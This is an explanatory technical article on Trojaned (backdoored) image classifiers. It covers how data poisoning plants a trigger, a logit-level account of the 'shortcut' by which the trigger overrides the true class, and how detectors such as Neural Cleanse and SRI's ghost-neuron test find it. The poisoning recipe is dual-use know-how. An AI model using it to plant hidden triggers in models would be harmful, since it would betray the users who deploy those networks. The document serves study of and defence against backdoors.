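# Shortcut features in Trojaned neural networks: how a trigger overrides the predicted class

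## What a Trojan is and what "shortcut" means

A Trojaned, or backdoored, neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On images without a sticker, the network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

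Trojans are dangerous because of how people obtain networks. Training is expensive, so many users pay another company to do it or download a trained network, then test the network on their own images. Those images do not contain the trigger, so the test does not reveal the Trojan.

The sticker changes the network's prediction even though the stop sign in the photograph is still red and eight-sided, and the network recognises such signs well without the sticker. The usual explanation is that poisoned training leaves a "shortcut" in the network's learned features, meaning a route from the trigger to the attacker's class that outweighs everything else in the picture. Researchers have used the word for several different things, however, and a precise definition requires a little arithmetic.

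### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels, and passes them through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. A feature is, loosely, any property of the image that a neuron or group of neurons responds to. A layer's activations are the image's coordinates in that layer's feature space.

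After the last inner layer, known as the penultimate layer, the calculation becomes very simple. Every class has its own set of weights, one for each penultimate neuron, and its own bias. The class's score, or logit, is the weighted sum of the activations plus the bias. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) writes it as

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\mathsf{T}}\,\mathbf{f}(x) + b_i$$

where $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the list of penultimate activations for image $x$, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of class $i$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Only the differences between logits count. Adding 10 to every one of them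 changes nothing.

The larger the winning class's lead, therefore, the harder the prediction is to overturn. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) defines the output margin of an image as the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. A large margin means the prediction is confident, but a slight disturbance can flip it when the margin is small.

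The weights and biases come from training. A training program feeds the network labelled images, uses a loss function to measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The labels specify the right answer, but nothing in the procedure specifies which features of the image the network should use to reach it, and an attacker can exploit that.

### How poisoning plants a Trojan

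In the usual attack, the attacker picks a target class and a trigger, takes a fraction of the training images, adds the trigger to each and changes their labels to the target class. These altered examples are poisoned samples. The class an image really belongs to is its source class. Training then proceeds on the mixture. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, write the quantity that training reduces as a sum of two losses, one for clean images with their true labels and one for triggered images with the target label:

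$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{\text{clean } x} \ell\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{triggered } x'} \ell\big(f(x'),\, t\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single image, $f(x)$ is the network's output for a clean image $x$, $y$ is that image's true class, $x'$ is a poisoned version of $x$, and $t$ is the target class. A network can make both terms small only if it classifies clean images correctly and uses the trigger as evidence for the target class.

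Gu and colleagues describe how an attacker free to choose the architecture could build one network to classify the image, another to detect the trigger, and a final stage that lets the trigger detector override the classifier. The user normally fixes the architecture, however, so the attacker uses poisoned training to find weights that make a single standard network do all three jobs. They tested this on a benchmark of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and for some pairings it was slightly lower.

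Those two figures are the standard measures of a Trojan. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines attack success rate as the fraction of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. An attack needs both to be high, since a user would reject a network with poor clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues reproduced a face-recognition attack whose trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses, and got 97.8% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. A speech-recognition attack with a noise pattern as its trigger reached 99% clean accuracy and 77% attack success. When researchers build Trojaned networks for study, they often require a minimum for both measures. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) required at least 97% clean accuracy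 and 95% attack success for its digit classifiers, and the Trojaned and clean networks both averaged 99% clean accuracy.

A network that ignores the trigger can still score above zero on attack success. If the test set has ten equally common classes and includes images of the target class, a perfect clean classifier scores 10%, because it correctly assigns that tenth of the images to the target class.

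Both measures assume that someone knows the trigger. Without it, a Trojan is hard to tell from bad training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting Trojans, describes false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors kept flagging networks that only made consistent mistakes. Adversarial examples caused similar trouble. Someone makes these after training by searching for a change to an input that fools a network nobody tampered with. Most such changes work on only one image, but "universal" ones work on many, as a trigger does, and the two can look the same from outside the network. That is one reason to look for the shortcut inside it.

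### The shortcut pathway

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave the idea its first statement, describing triggers as shortcuts out of the regions that belong to other classes and into the region of the target class. A year later Sikka and colleagues called it a "shortcut pathway" and treated it as a hypothesis that work on Trojan detection already shared. In terms of logits, the hypothesis comes to three conditions:

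1. The trigger activates certain features.
2. The contribution of those features to the target class's logit exceeds the margin by which the true class leads the target class.
3. The same features contribute little to the target class's logit on clean inputs.

For example, a three-class classifier might give an image of a cat logits of 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. The attacker's target class is truck, and one neuron in the penultimate layer responds to the trigger. Its activation is 0 on the clean image and 4 when the trigger is present. Its weight to truck is 2, so with the trigger it adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the truck logit and nothing to the others.

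| Class | Logit, clean | Probability, clean | Logit, triggered | Probability, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 97.6% | 6 | 4.7% |
| Dog | 2 | 1.8% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Truck | 1 | 0.7% | 9 | 95.2% |

The cat logit is still 6, which was enough for near-certainty without the trigger, but the network now predicts "truck" because the truck logit is 9. The trigger can change the prediction without hiding the cat or damaging the features that respond to it.

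The attack would also work with a weight smaller than 2. Truck starts 5 behind cat, and the trigger neuron contributes 4 times its weight, so any weight above 5/4 = 1.25 puts truck ahead. At 1.5, truck has a probability of about 73%. On clean images the neuron's activation is 0, so the weight has no effect and the network can keep its full clean accuracy while carrying a Trojan.

To change the prediction to the target class, truck, the trigger has to overcome the predicted class's lead over truck, which is 5 on the clean image. This is larger than the margin as *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* defines it, which is the lead over the runner-up. The runner-up here is dog, so the margin is 4.

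That lead also varies from image to image. Suppose another photograph shows a cat so clearly that its logits are 12 for cat and 1 for truck. The same trigger raises the truck logit only to 9, so the network still predicts cat. The weight would have to exceed 11/4, or 2.75, to change the prediction. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* therefore requires the target class to win by a positive margin on any poisoned input. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) makes the stronger claim that once the network recognises the Trojan's features, it predicts the target class regardless of other features. This can't be literally true, because a large enough lead can exceed any finite contribution. In practice, training makes the contribution large enough for nearly all the images the network will see, and the exceptions bring the attack success rate below 100%.

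The example simplifies real networks, partly by treating the trigger's effect as the same fixed amount added to every image's activations. Real networks can come close to this. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) reports that in at least one layer, a trigger often shifts the activations of many images in nearly the same direction, consistently enough that adding that direction to the activations imitates the trigger and subtracting it weakens or removes the effect. This layer tends to be earlier for simple trigger patterns than for complicated ones.

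The trigger in the example also changes only the truck logit. In experiments, *MM-BD* (2022) found that a backdoor raises the target class's logit and, more importantly for detection, lowers the other classes' logits. Suppose the trigger neuron also had a weight of −1 to cat. The trigger would then reduce the cat logit from 6 to 2, equal to dog's, and a weight to truck of just over 0.25 would be enough to make truck the predicted class. The contribution in the second condition is therefore best read as what the trigger adds to the target class's logit minus what it adds to the true class's logit.

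A large bias for the target class can also make it easier for a trigger to change the prediction. In one Trojaned network examined in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, the target class had the largest bias. A bias can't replace the trigger, though, because it adds the same amount to the class's score on every image, with or without a trigger. Raising truck's bias by 2 would reduce the gap the trigger has to close from 5 to 3, but it would also raise truck's probability on the clean cat image from 0.7% to 4.7%.

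### The dispute over clean inputs

The condition researchers disagree about is that trigger features stay inactive on clean inputs. The evidence for it is fairly direct. In the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network (a layer that scans the image for local patterns), Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active "if and only if" the trigger was present. That network's trigger produced a random wrong label, so the finding is evidence about what the trigger activates, not about a route to one particular class. Liu and colleagues saw similar neurons in the face and speech networks. They then deleted neurons in order, starting with those least active on clean images, until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%. By then attack success had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces and from 77% to 13% for speech. Deleting neurons gives better evidence than observing activations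 because it shows that the Trojan depended on neurons the clean task mostly didn't need.

Other results suggest that the condition does not hold in general. Liu and colleagues built a second version of the attack that concentrates clean and Trojan behaviour on the same neurons so that it survives such deletion. Sikka and colleagues report that the neurons carrying the trigger also respond to clean inputs, even when the attacker has not designed the attack that way. Gu and colleagues' own figures also fit poorly with "if and only if". They multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by up to 100, then retrained the later layers of their network on Swedish road signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, as they had predicted, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. If those neurons had been inactive on clean Swedish signs, amplifying them should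 have had little effect on clean accuracy.

A Trojan can still work when the third condition fails, probably because normal behaviour on clean inputs only requires the trigger features to contribute less than the true class's lead. In the cat example, the trigger neuron could have an activation of 1 on the clean image, raising the truck score from 1 to 3, and the network would still answer "cat" with a probability of about 94%. The activation could reach almost 2.5 without changing the answer. On clean images of trucks, it would help the network answer correctly. Training therefore does little to separate trigger features from the ordinary features of the target class, and the third condition is better seen as a description of some Trojans than as a requirement for a Trojan to work.

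### Other things called shortcuts

The use of "shortcut" that a reader is most likely to meet in a description of a network is the one least related to Trojans. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers with "shortcut connections", now usually called skip connections, which were meant to make very deep networks trainable. A skip connection carries the input $x$ of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output $\mathcal{F}(x)$, giving $\mathcal{F}(x) + x$. On a standard image benchmark, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and adding skip connections lowered the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.03%. Engineers put these connections in before training begins, and every input passes through them. A clean ResNet and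 a Trojaned ResNet of the same design have the same skip connections, so the difference between the two must lie elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues, who studied ResNets among other networks, used "short cut" in another sense. They measured how closely the activations of each pair of neurons rise and fall together over a set of inputs. A short cut in their sense is a strong correlation between a neuron in a shallow layer, near the input, and a neuron in a deep layer, near the output, whether or not the two are directly connected. A shortcut pathway could well produce such a correlation, because a small local trigger would excite early neurons and, through them, the late neurons that favour the target class. But a correlation alone does not establish such a pathway, because two neurons can fire together even when the later one has almost no weight to any class and so contributes negligibly to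 the logits.

The remaining use of "shortcut" comes from research on networks that nobody attacked. It starts with spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but do not define the class. For example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" quite well, although a cow on a beach is still a cow. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-labelling service a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

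Beery and colleagues also measured the effect of location, using automatic wildlife cameras that each photograph a single fixed scene. A classifier trained on images from ten camera sites misclassified 19% of new animal images from those sites and 41% of images from sites it had never seen, though the animals were of the same kinds and came from the same region. Cropping the images to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The scenery behind the animal therefore probably explains only part of the difference, and lighting and camera angle also vary between sites.

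Shortcut learning happens when a network comes to rely on such a link. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. No test with the original layout could have revealed this, since both rules give the same answers there.

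In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which appear when a model bases its decisions on such correlations. They note that what counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task is to classify habitats, the grass is the relevant feature and the cow is the distraction. They also count data poisoning as a way to introduce spurious correlations deliberately, which makes a Trojan a special case of shortcut learning, where the trigger plays the role that grass plays in classifying cows.

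A shortcut pathway closely resembles a learned shortcut, but it has to meet a stricter test than most learned shortcuts do, because a trigger must make the network predict the trigger's class even when the true class is in plain view. The cow on the beach shows what happens when a familiar cue is missing. Geirhos and colleagues also mention the reverse, in which a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. The background alone produces that class, but the picture contains no other object for the network to recognize instead. Ordinary training can apparently produce cues that an attacker could use in the same way as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these cues "natural Trojans" and give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass.

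## The smallest change that forces a class: Neural Cleanse, 2019

A defender who suspects a Trojan does not know the trigger, and so can't add it to an image and watch which neurons respond. Neural Cleanse, a test by Wang and colleagues, requires only the network and some clean images. If a small sticker sends every image to one class, that class must be unusually easy to reach from all the others. The test therefore measures how small a change will force images into each class, and flags any class that needs a much smaller change than the rest.

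### A short distance to the target

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and its prediction changes when an input crosses a boundary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three classes on a line. Suppose the network assigns inputs below 3 to class A, inputs from 3 to 6 to class B and inputs above 6 to class C, and the input farthest from A lies at 8. That input has to move 5 units to reach A, so no smaller change can send every input there.

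Poisoned training with A as the target class adds a second axis, the "trigger dimension". Inputs without the trigger are at 0 on this axis, and the network assigns anything above 1 to A. Every input in B and C, including the one at 8, is therefore only 1 unit away from A.

In symbols, $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ is the smallest change that makes the network assign every input to class $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger for that class. If $t$ is the target of a Trojan, then according to Wang and colleagues

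$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left half follows almost directly from the definition of a Trojan. The trigger is a change that sends every input to the target class, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger, though it may well be smaller. The right half, where $\ll$ means "far smaller than", is an assumption. It requires the attacker to keep the trigger small to avoid notice and every other class to be hard to force, neither of which has to be true.

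### Searching for the smallest pattern

The test treats each class in turn as the possible target and searches for a small pattern that forces it. Two sets of numbers describe the pattern. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern covers it, and $\Delta$ gives the pattern's colours. A pixel with original brightness $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. With a mask value of 0.25, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 200 becomes 125. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied use only 0 and 1, but the values in between let a program improve the mask in small steps, much as training improves weights. The network's own weights stay fixed. Over a set of clean images, the program minimises

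$$\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is the loss when the network fails to assign the altered image to class $t$. The second penalizes size using the L1 norm $\lVert m\rVert_1$, which is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid 4×4 square has a norm of 16. The norm measures the area covered, so a bright red patch counts the same as a grey one of the same shape. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the pattern forced class $t$ on more than 99% of the clean images.

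A successful search therefore produces a working pattern for every class, including classes that nobody attacked. Only the sizes can reveal a Trojan, and the last step looks for a size that is abnormally low. Suppose a network has five classes and the search returns norms of 60, 55, 58, 62 and 12. Their median is 58. The distances from the median are 2, 3, 0, 4 and 46, and the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation, is 3. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times this deviation, here about 4.45. (The constant puts the index on the same scale as standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve.)

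| Class | Norm | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 55 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 46 | 10.3 |

The test flags a class if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2, so class 5 is flagged by a wide margin. A test using the ordinary standard deviation would have missed class 5, because its norm of 12 inflates the standard deviation so much that the norm is less than two standard deviations below the mean.

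The index also depends heavily on the other classes. If the norms were 60, 30, 58, 90 and 12, the median would still be 58, but the median absolute deviation would rise to 28 and the index of the last class would fall to 1.1. The test would then pass the network as clean, even though the pattern for that class would be as small as before. With only two classes, the test can't work. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index is then always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, because both norms are equally far from their median.

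### Six Trojaned networks

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six Trojaned networks. They trained four of them by the poisoning method of Gu and colleagues: a digit classifier with 10 classes, a road-sign classifier with 43, and two face classifiers, PubFig with 65 people and YouTube Face with 1,283. In these four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognise 2,622 people and came from the inventors of a different method, Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Their triggers cover 7% of the image. All six triggers succeeded on at least 97% of images.

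Every Trojaned network had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart had one below 2. The target class always had the smallest norm. The sample is small, though, and slightly smaller than it looks, because the two Trojan Attack networks share one clean original.

The test also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues think these classes really are easier to force than the others. Chance could also explain them. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 29 of the 1,283 classes. But the clean YouTube Face network had no flagged classes, so its norms can't follow a bell curve closely, and the 23 remain hard to explain. The number also depends on how thoroughly the program searches. A version that used less computation stopped early, then finished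 the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 others chosen at random. It found the same target class with 9 false alarms.

Whatever their cause, the false alarms make a short distance weaker evidence of a planted shortcut. The results in *TABOR* weaken it further, because Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that the test often failed when they varied the trigger's size, shape and position.

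### Planted and recovered triggers

For the target class, the pattern that the search recovers should resemble the trigger that the attacker planted. The sizes, measured as mask norms, compare as follows:

| Network | Planted trigger | Recovered pattern | Recovered as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
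| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% |

The left half of the inequality holds for all six networks. In the first four, the recovered pattern appears in the same corner as the planted square and looks roughly like it, though some pixels are missing and many are no longer white in the colour images. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appears in a different part of the image and looks nothing like the planted trigger. The Trojan Square pattern is at least ten times smaller than the planted trigger, but the Trojan Watermark pattern is only about six times smaller, although Wang and colleagues describe both as at least ten times smaller.

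Neural Cleanse suggests two reasons for the mismatch. The network may never have learned the exact shape and colour of the trigger, and the size penalty removes any pixels the attack doesn't need. Either way, the network learned to respond to a broader family of patterns than the trigger the attacker planted, and that trigger need not be the smallest or most effective of them. In PubFig, a pattern less than a third the size of the square is enough to reach the target class, so much of the square was redundant.

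### Evidence from inside the network

Besides measuring pixels, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the penultimate layer by how much their activations differed between clean and triggered images. When they kept the top 1% and set all the others to zero, the attack still worked. In the digit and road-sign networks, whose penultimate layers have 512 neurons, the top 1% is about five neurons.

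The masking test is the study's most direct evidence for a shortcut pathway, although the paper reports it in one sentence and gives no success rates. It is weaker evidence than it first appears, because masking also removes the evidence for the true class. In the earlier cat example, silencing every neuron except the trigger neuron would drop the cat logit from 6 to 0, ignoring biases, and "truck" would win even if the trigger neuron's weight to truck were 0.1 instead of 2. The test therefore shows that a few neurons favour the target class, but not that they could overcome the true class's lead with the rest of the network active. The trigger does overcome that lead in the intact network, but the remaining 99% of neurons may contribute to that result.

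Pruning suggests that the neurons that respond most to the recovered pattern do help the attack succeed. When Wang and colleagues deleted neurons from the road-sign network's penultimate layer, starting with the most responsive, they had to remove about 30% to bring attack success close to zero. Clean accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points. The top 1% of these neurons are enough on their own for the attack to work, but it can also work without them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to redundant routes through the network. In YouTube Face, whose penultimate layer has only 160 neurons, trigger and ordinary features were harder to separate. By the time attack success had fallen to 1.6%, clean accuracy had dropped from 97.6% to 81.4%. Deleting neurons in the last convolutional layer worked much better. Removing at most 8% of them brought attack success below 1% in all four of the networks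 with white squares, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%.

Neural Cleanse also tests whether the recovered pattern works through the same neurons as the planted trigger. On average, both activated the top 1% of neurons far more than clean images did. In the road-sign network, the average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered pattern and 304 with the planted trigger. The 43 is further evidence that trigger features can be active on clean inputs. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered pattern activated these neurons only about half as strongly as the planted trigger did, but it forced the target class just as reliably.

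In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons separately for the recovered pattern and the planted trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. A result of 1 would mean identical lists. The four networks with white squares scored between 0.58 and 0.89, but Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark scored only 0.10 and 0.12. For lists of equal length, that means about a fifth of the neurons were the same. Deleting 30% of the neurons in Trojan Square, chosen by their response to the recovered pattern, cut that pattern's success rate to 10.1% but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%. The recovered pattern therefore led to the target class largely through neurons that the planted trigger didn't need.

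For the other four networks, a retraining experiment gives good evidence that the recovered pattern and the planted trigger work by a common route. Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the clean training images, added the recovered pattern to a fifth of those, kept the correct labels and trained the network on them for one pass. The planted trigger, which was not in the retraining images, then succeeded on at most 6.7% of images. After retraining on clean images alone, it still succeeded on more than 93%, so teaching the network to ignore the recovered pattern must have disabled the planted trigger too. The experiment is much less informative for the Trojan Attack networks, because retraining on clean images alone reduced attack success to 10.9% in one and 0% in the other.

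A network can also have several triggers for one class. Wang and colleagues trained a road-sign network with the same white square in nine different positions, all leading to the same target class. One round of search and retraining removed only one of the nine triggers, and it took three rounds to bring the success rates of all nine below 5%.

### Pixels and features

The norm of a mask is a distance in pixels, while the shortcut hypothesis is about features. Qiu and colleagues restate the idea as a shortcut in "latent space", another name for feature space, but we cannot tell from a small norm which features a pattern activates or how they affect the logits. Some patterns can force a class without any trigger feature. Guo and colleagues found patterns as compact as a real trigger that worked while covering the road sign. In the cat example, this would be like lowering the cat logit instead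 of raising the truck logit. A pattern can also depict the class. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search on a ten-class image classifier produced a pattern for "airplane", a class nobody had poisoned, that looked like an airplane.

A Trojaned class does not always have an unusually small norm. Wang and colleagues enlarged the trigger, a white square on 32×32 road-sign images, from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. Once it grew beyond 14×14, the target class's norm was similar to the others and the test missed it. The test also failed when they planted separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 classes. Each of those classes still had a smaller norm than any untouched class, but there were too many of them for one to be an outlier. Faint triggers spread over the whole image are hard to find for a different reason: the penalty on area pushes the search towards a few extreme pixels. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal,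 Anand and colleagues, 2026) attributes the test's failure on Trojaned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to its assumption that the trigger is a small patch. On those models, the test ranked Trojaned networks above clean ones 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

The pixel results are therefore what a feature-space shortcut would produce, but they can have other causes. The neuron results are better evidence of a shortcut, particularly in the four networks where the planted and recovered patterns shared most of their neurons and retraining against one disabled the other.

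In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, a separate group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), measured mainly at the penultimate layer. For each class, they computed one shared change that altered the network's answers on images from all the other classes, and a separate change for each image that pushed it into the class. If a Trojan shortcut leads to that class, both kinds of change should use it and produce similar activations. In a Trojaned network, the similarity was close to 1 for the target class and scattered around 0 for the rest, as it was for every class in clean networks. A detector based on this similarity correctly identified 82 of 85 Trojaned networks and 84 of 85 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse got 48 and 54 right. The comparison somewhat favours the hypothesis, because the shared change only had to alter the answers and could send images to any class, so in a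 clean network the two changes may differ because they lead to different classes.

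## A few neurons that carry the trigger: the SRI study, 2020

The detectors described so far all search for a change to the input, but they can find one that has little to do with the planted trigger. Sikka and colleagues at SRI International tried to find the shortcut without searching for an input change. They gave the network ordinary images, looked for neurons that already favoured a class the network had not chosen, and raised those neurons' activations. If doing this to a handful of neurons could ruin the network's accuracy, the network probably contained a Trojan.

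### What the earlier detectors had shown

Sikka and colleagues credited the idea of a shortcut in feature space to three earlier detectors: Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and Cassandra. Neural Cleanse had some evidence from neurons, but the other two measured only changes to the input.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, designed a test that needs neither clean images nor access to the network's weights. They used the network's outputs to reconstruct training images, then trained a second network to generate a trigger for any given class. Like Neural Cleanse, the test flags a class if an unusually small change to the images makes the network predict it. It made no mistakes on five Trojaned networks and their clean counterparts, and the target class needed a much smaller change than the others. Chen and colleagues explain this by picturing poisoned samples as extra points, labelled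 with the target class, that training places close to the legitimate points. The experiments confirm that the change is small, but this explanation is only an intuition.

In *Cassandra*, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) explicitly proposed a similar hypothesis, that a Trojan alters the boundaries between classes and so makes the network easier to fool. They computed universal perturbations, which are patterns that change a network's answer on most images, and trained a classifier to tell Trojaned networks from clean ones by these patterns. On 1,000 road-sign networks, the classifier was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 74.0% for Neural Cleanse.

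That result shows that the two kinds of network respond differently to perturbations, but it doesn't show that a shorter distance is the main difference. Zhang and colleagues measured distance as "attack difficulty", the size of the pattern divided by the share of images it fools. On a smaller set of 200 networks, adding this number raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 92.5%. Most of the accuracy came from the patterns themselves, and a classifier can use a difference between patterns whatever its cause.

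### Ghost neurons

Sikka and colleagues argue that a Trojaned network encodes the trigger in a small set of neurons in the penultimate layer, and that these neurons also contribute to the target class's score on clean images. They call these "ghost neurons" because they provide clues to the trigger when it is absent. They also call them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one kind of thing. They mapped which parts of several images activated one such neuron, and found that both the trigger and ordinary parts of the picture did.

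The method depends on this double role. For every neuron $z$ and every class $c_k$, it computes an average over a set $\mathcal{X}$ of clean images:

$$\alpha_k^z = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \mathrm{Attr}\big(f(x),\,c_k,\,z\big)$$

$\mathrm{Attr}$, the attribution, measures how much the neuron contributes to the score of class $c_k$. It is counterfactual when $c_k$ is not the class the network predicts. An example is a neuron's contribution to the "truck" score for an image the network classifies as a cat.

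One of the two measures Sikka and colleagues used multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, which is how fast the class's score rises as the activation rises. In the penultimate layer, the gradient of a logit is the neuron's weight to that class. A trigger neuron with a weight of 2 to truck and an activation of 1 on clean cat images has an attribution of 2. If its activation on clean images were 0, its attribution would be 0 however large its weight. The method would then not rank the neuron highly, so it could miss a Trojan whose trigger features are inactive on clean inputs.

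With the attributions in hand, the test takes each class in turn as the possible target:

1. Rank the penultimate neurons by their attribution to that class.
2. Excite the highest-ranked neurons by setting their activations to twice the largest activation in the layer.
3. Excite more neurons, in order of rank, and record the network's accuracy on clean images at each step.

Suppose the largest activation in the cat classifier's penultimate layer is 5, so that an excited neuron has an activation of 10. The trigger neuron, with its weight of 2, contributes 20 to the truck logit. Cat led truck by 5 in the first photograph and by 11 in the clearer one, so exciting this one neuron changes both predictions. A clean network might instead recognise trucks with many neurons that each have a weight of 0.2. Each excited neuron adds about 2 to the truck logit, so changing the first prediction takes three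 neurons and changing the second takes six. Accuracy therefore declines gradually as more neurons are excited in the clean network, rather than collapsing immediately as it does in the Trojaned one.

A clean network also fails if the test excites enough neurons, so only the speed of the decline can reveal a Trojan. The test can also excite a neuron far more than the trigger does. In this example, the excited activation is 10, compared with 4 when the trigger is present. The test therefore measures how strongly a few neurons could push the network towards a class, but it does not establish that the trigger activates them that strongly.

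Sikka and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the accuracy curves of one Trojaned and one clean network. Their evidence from many networks comes from using such curves to detect Trojans. Unlike Liu and colleagues in the earlier *Fine-Pruning*, they did not delete the ghost neurons to see whether the attack stopped working.

### Why a robust trigger might use few neurons

Sikka and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the trigger should end up in a few neurons. They assume that the attacker wants a robust trigger, such as a sticker that still works when it is slightly dirty or crooked. To simplify the algebra, they consider a network with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The network's score is $\langle z, w\rangle$, the sum of its penultimate activations $z$ weighted by $w$, and the sign of the score determines the class. For an image with label $c$, the loss is $g(-c\langle z,w\rangle)$,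 where $g$ is a function that never decreases, so the loss is at least as large when the score's sign differs from the label's as when they match.

Now suppose that a small change to the triggered image can shift every activation by up to $\delta_w$. In the worst case, the change reduces each neuron's contribution by $\delta_w |w_i|$. Training against this worst case gives the loss

$$g\big(\delta_w \lVert w\rVert_1 - c\langle z,w\rangle\big)$$

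and the expected update to each weight is proportional to

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g'(\cdot)\,\big(c\,z_i - \mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\delta_w\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, $g'$ is the slope of the loss, and $\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The term $c\,z_i$ strengthens a neuron's weight when its activation supports the label. The other term pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, $\delta_w$.

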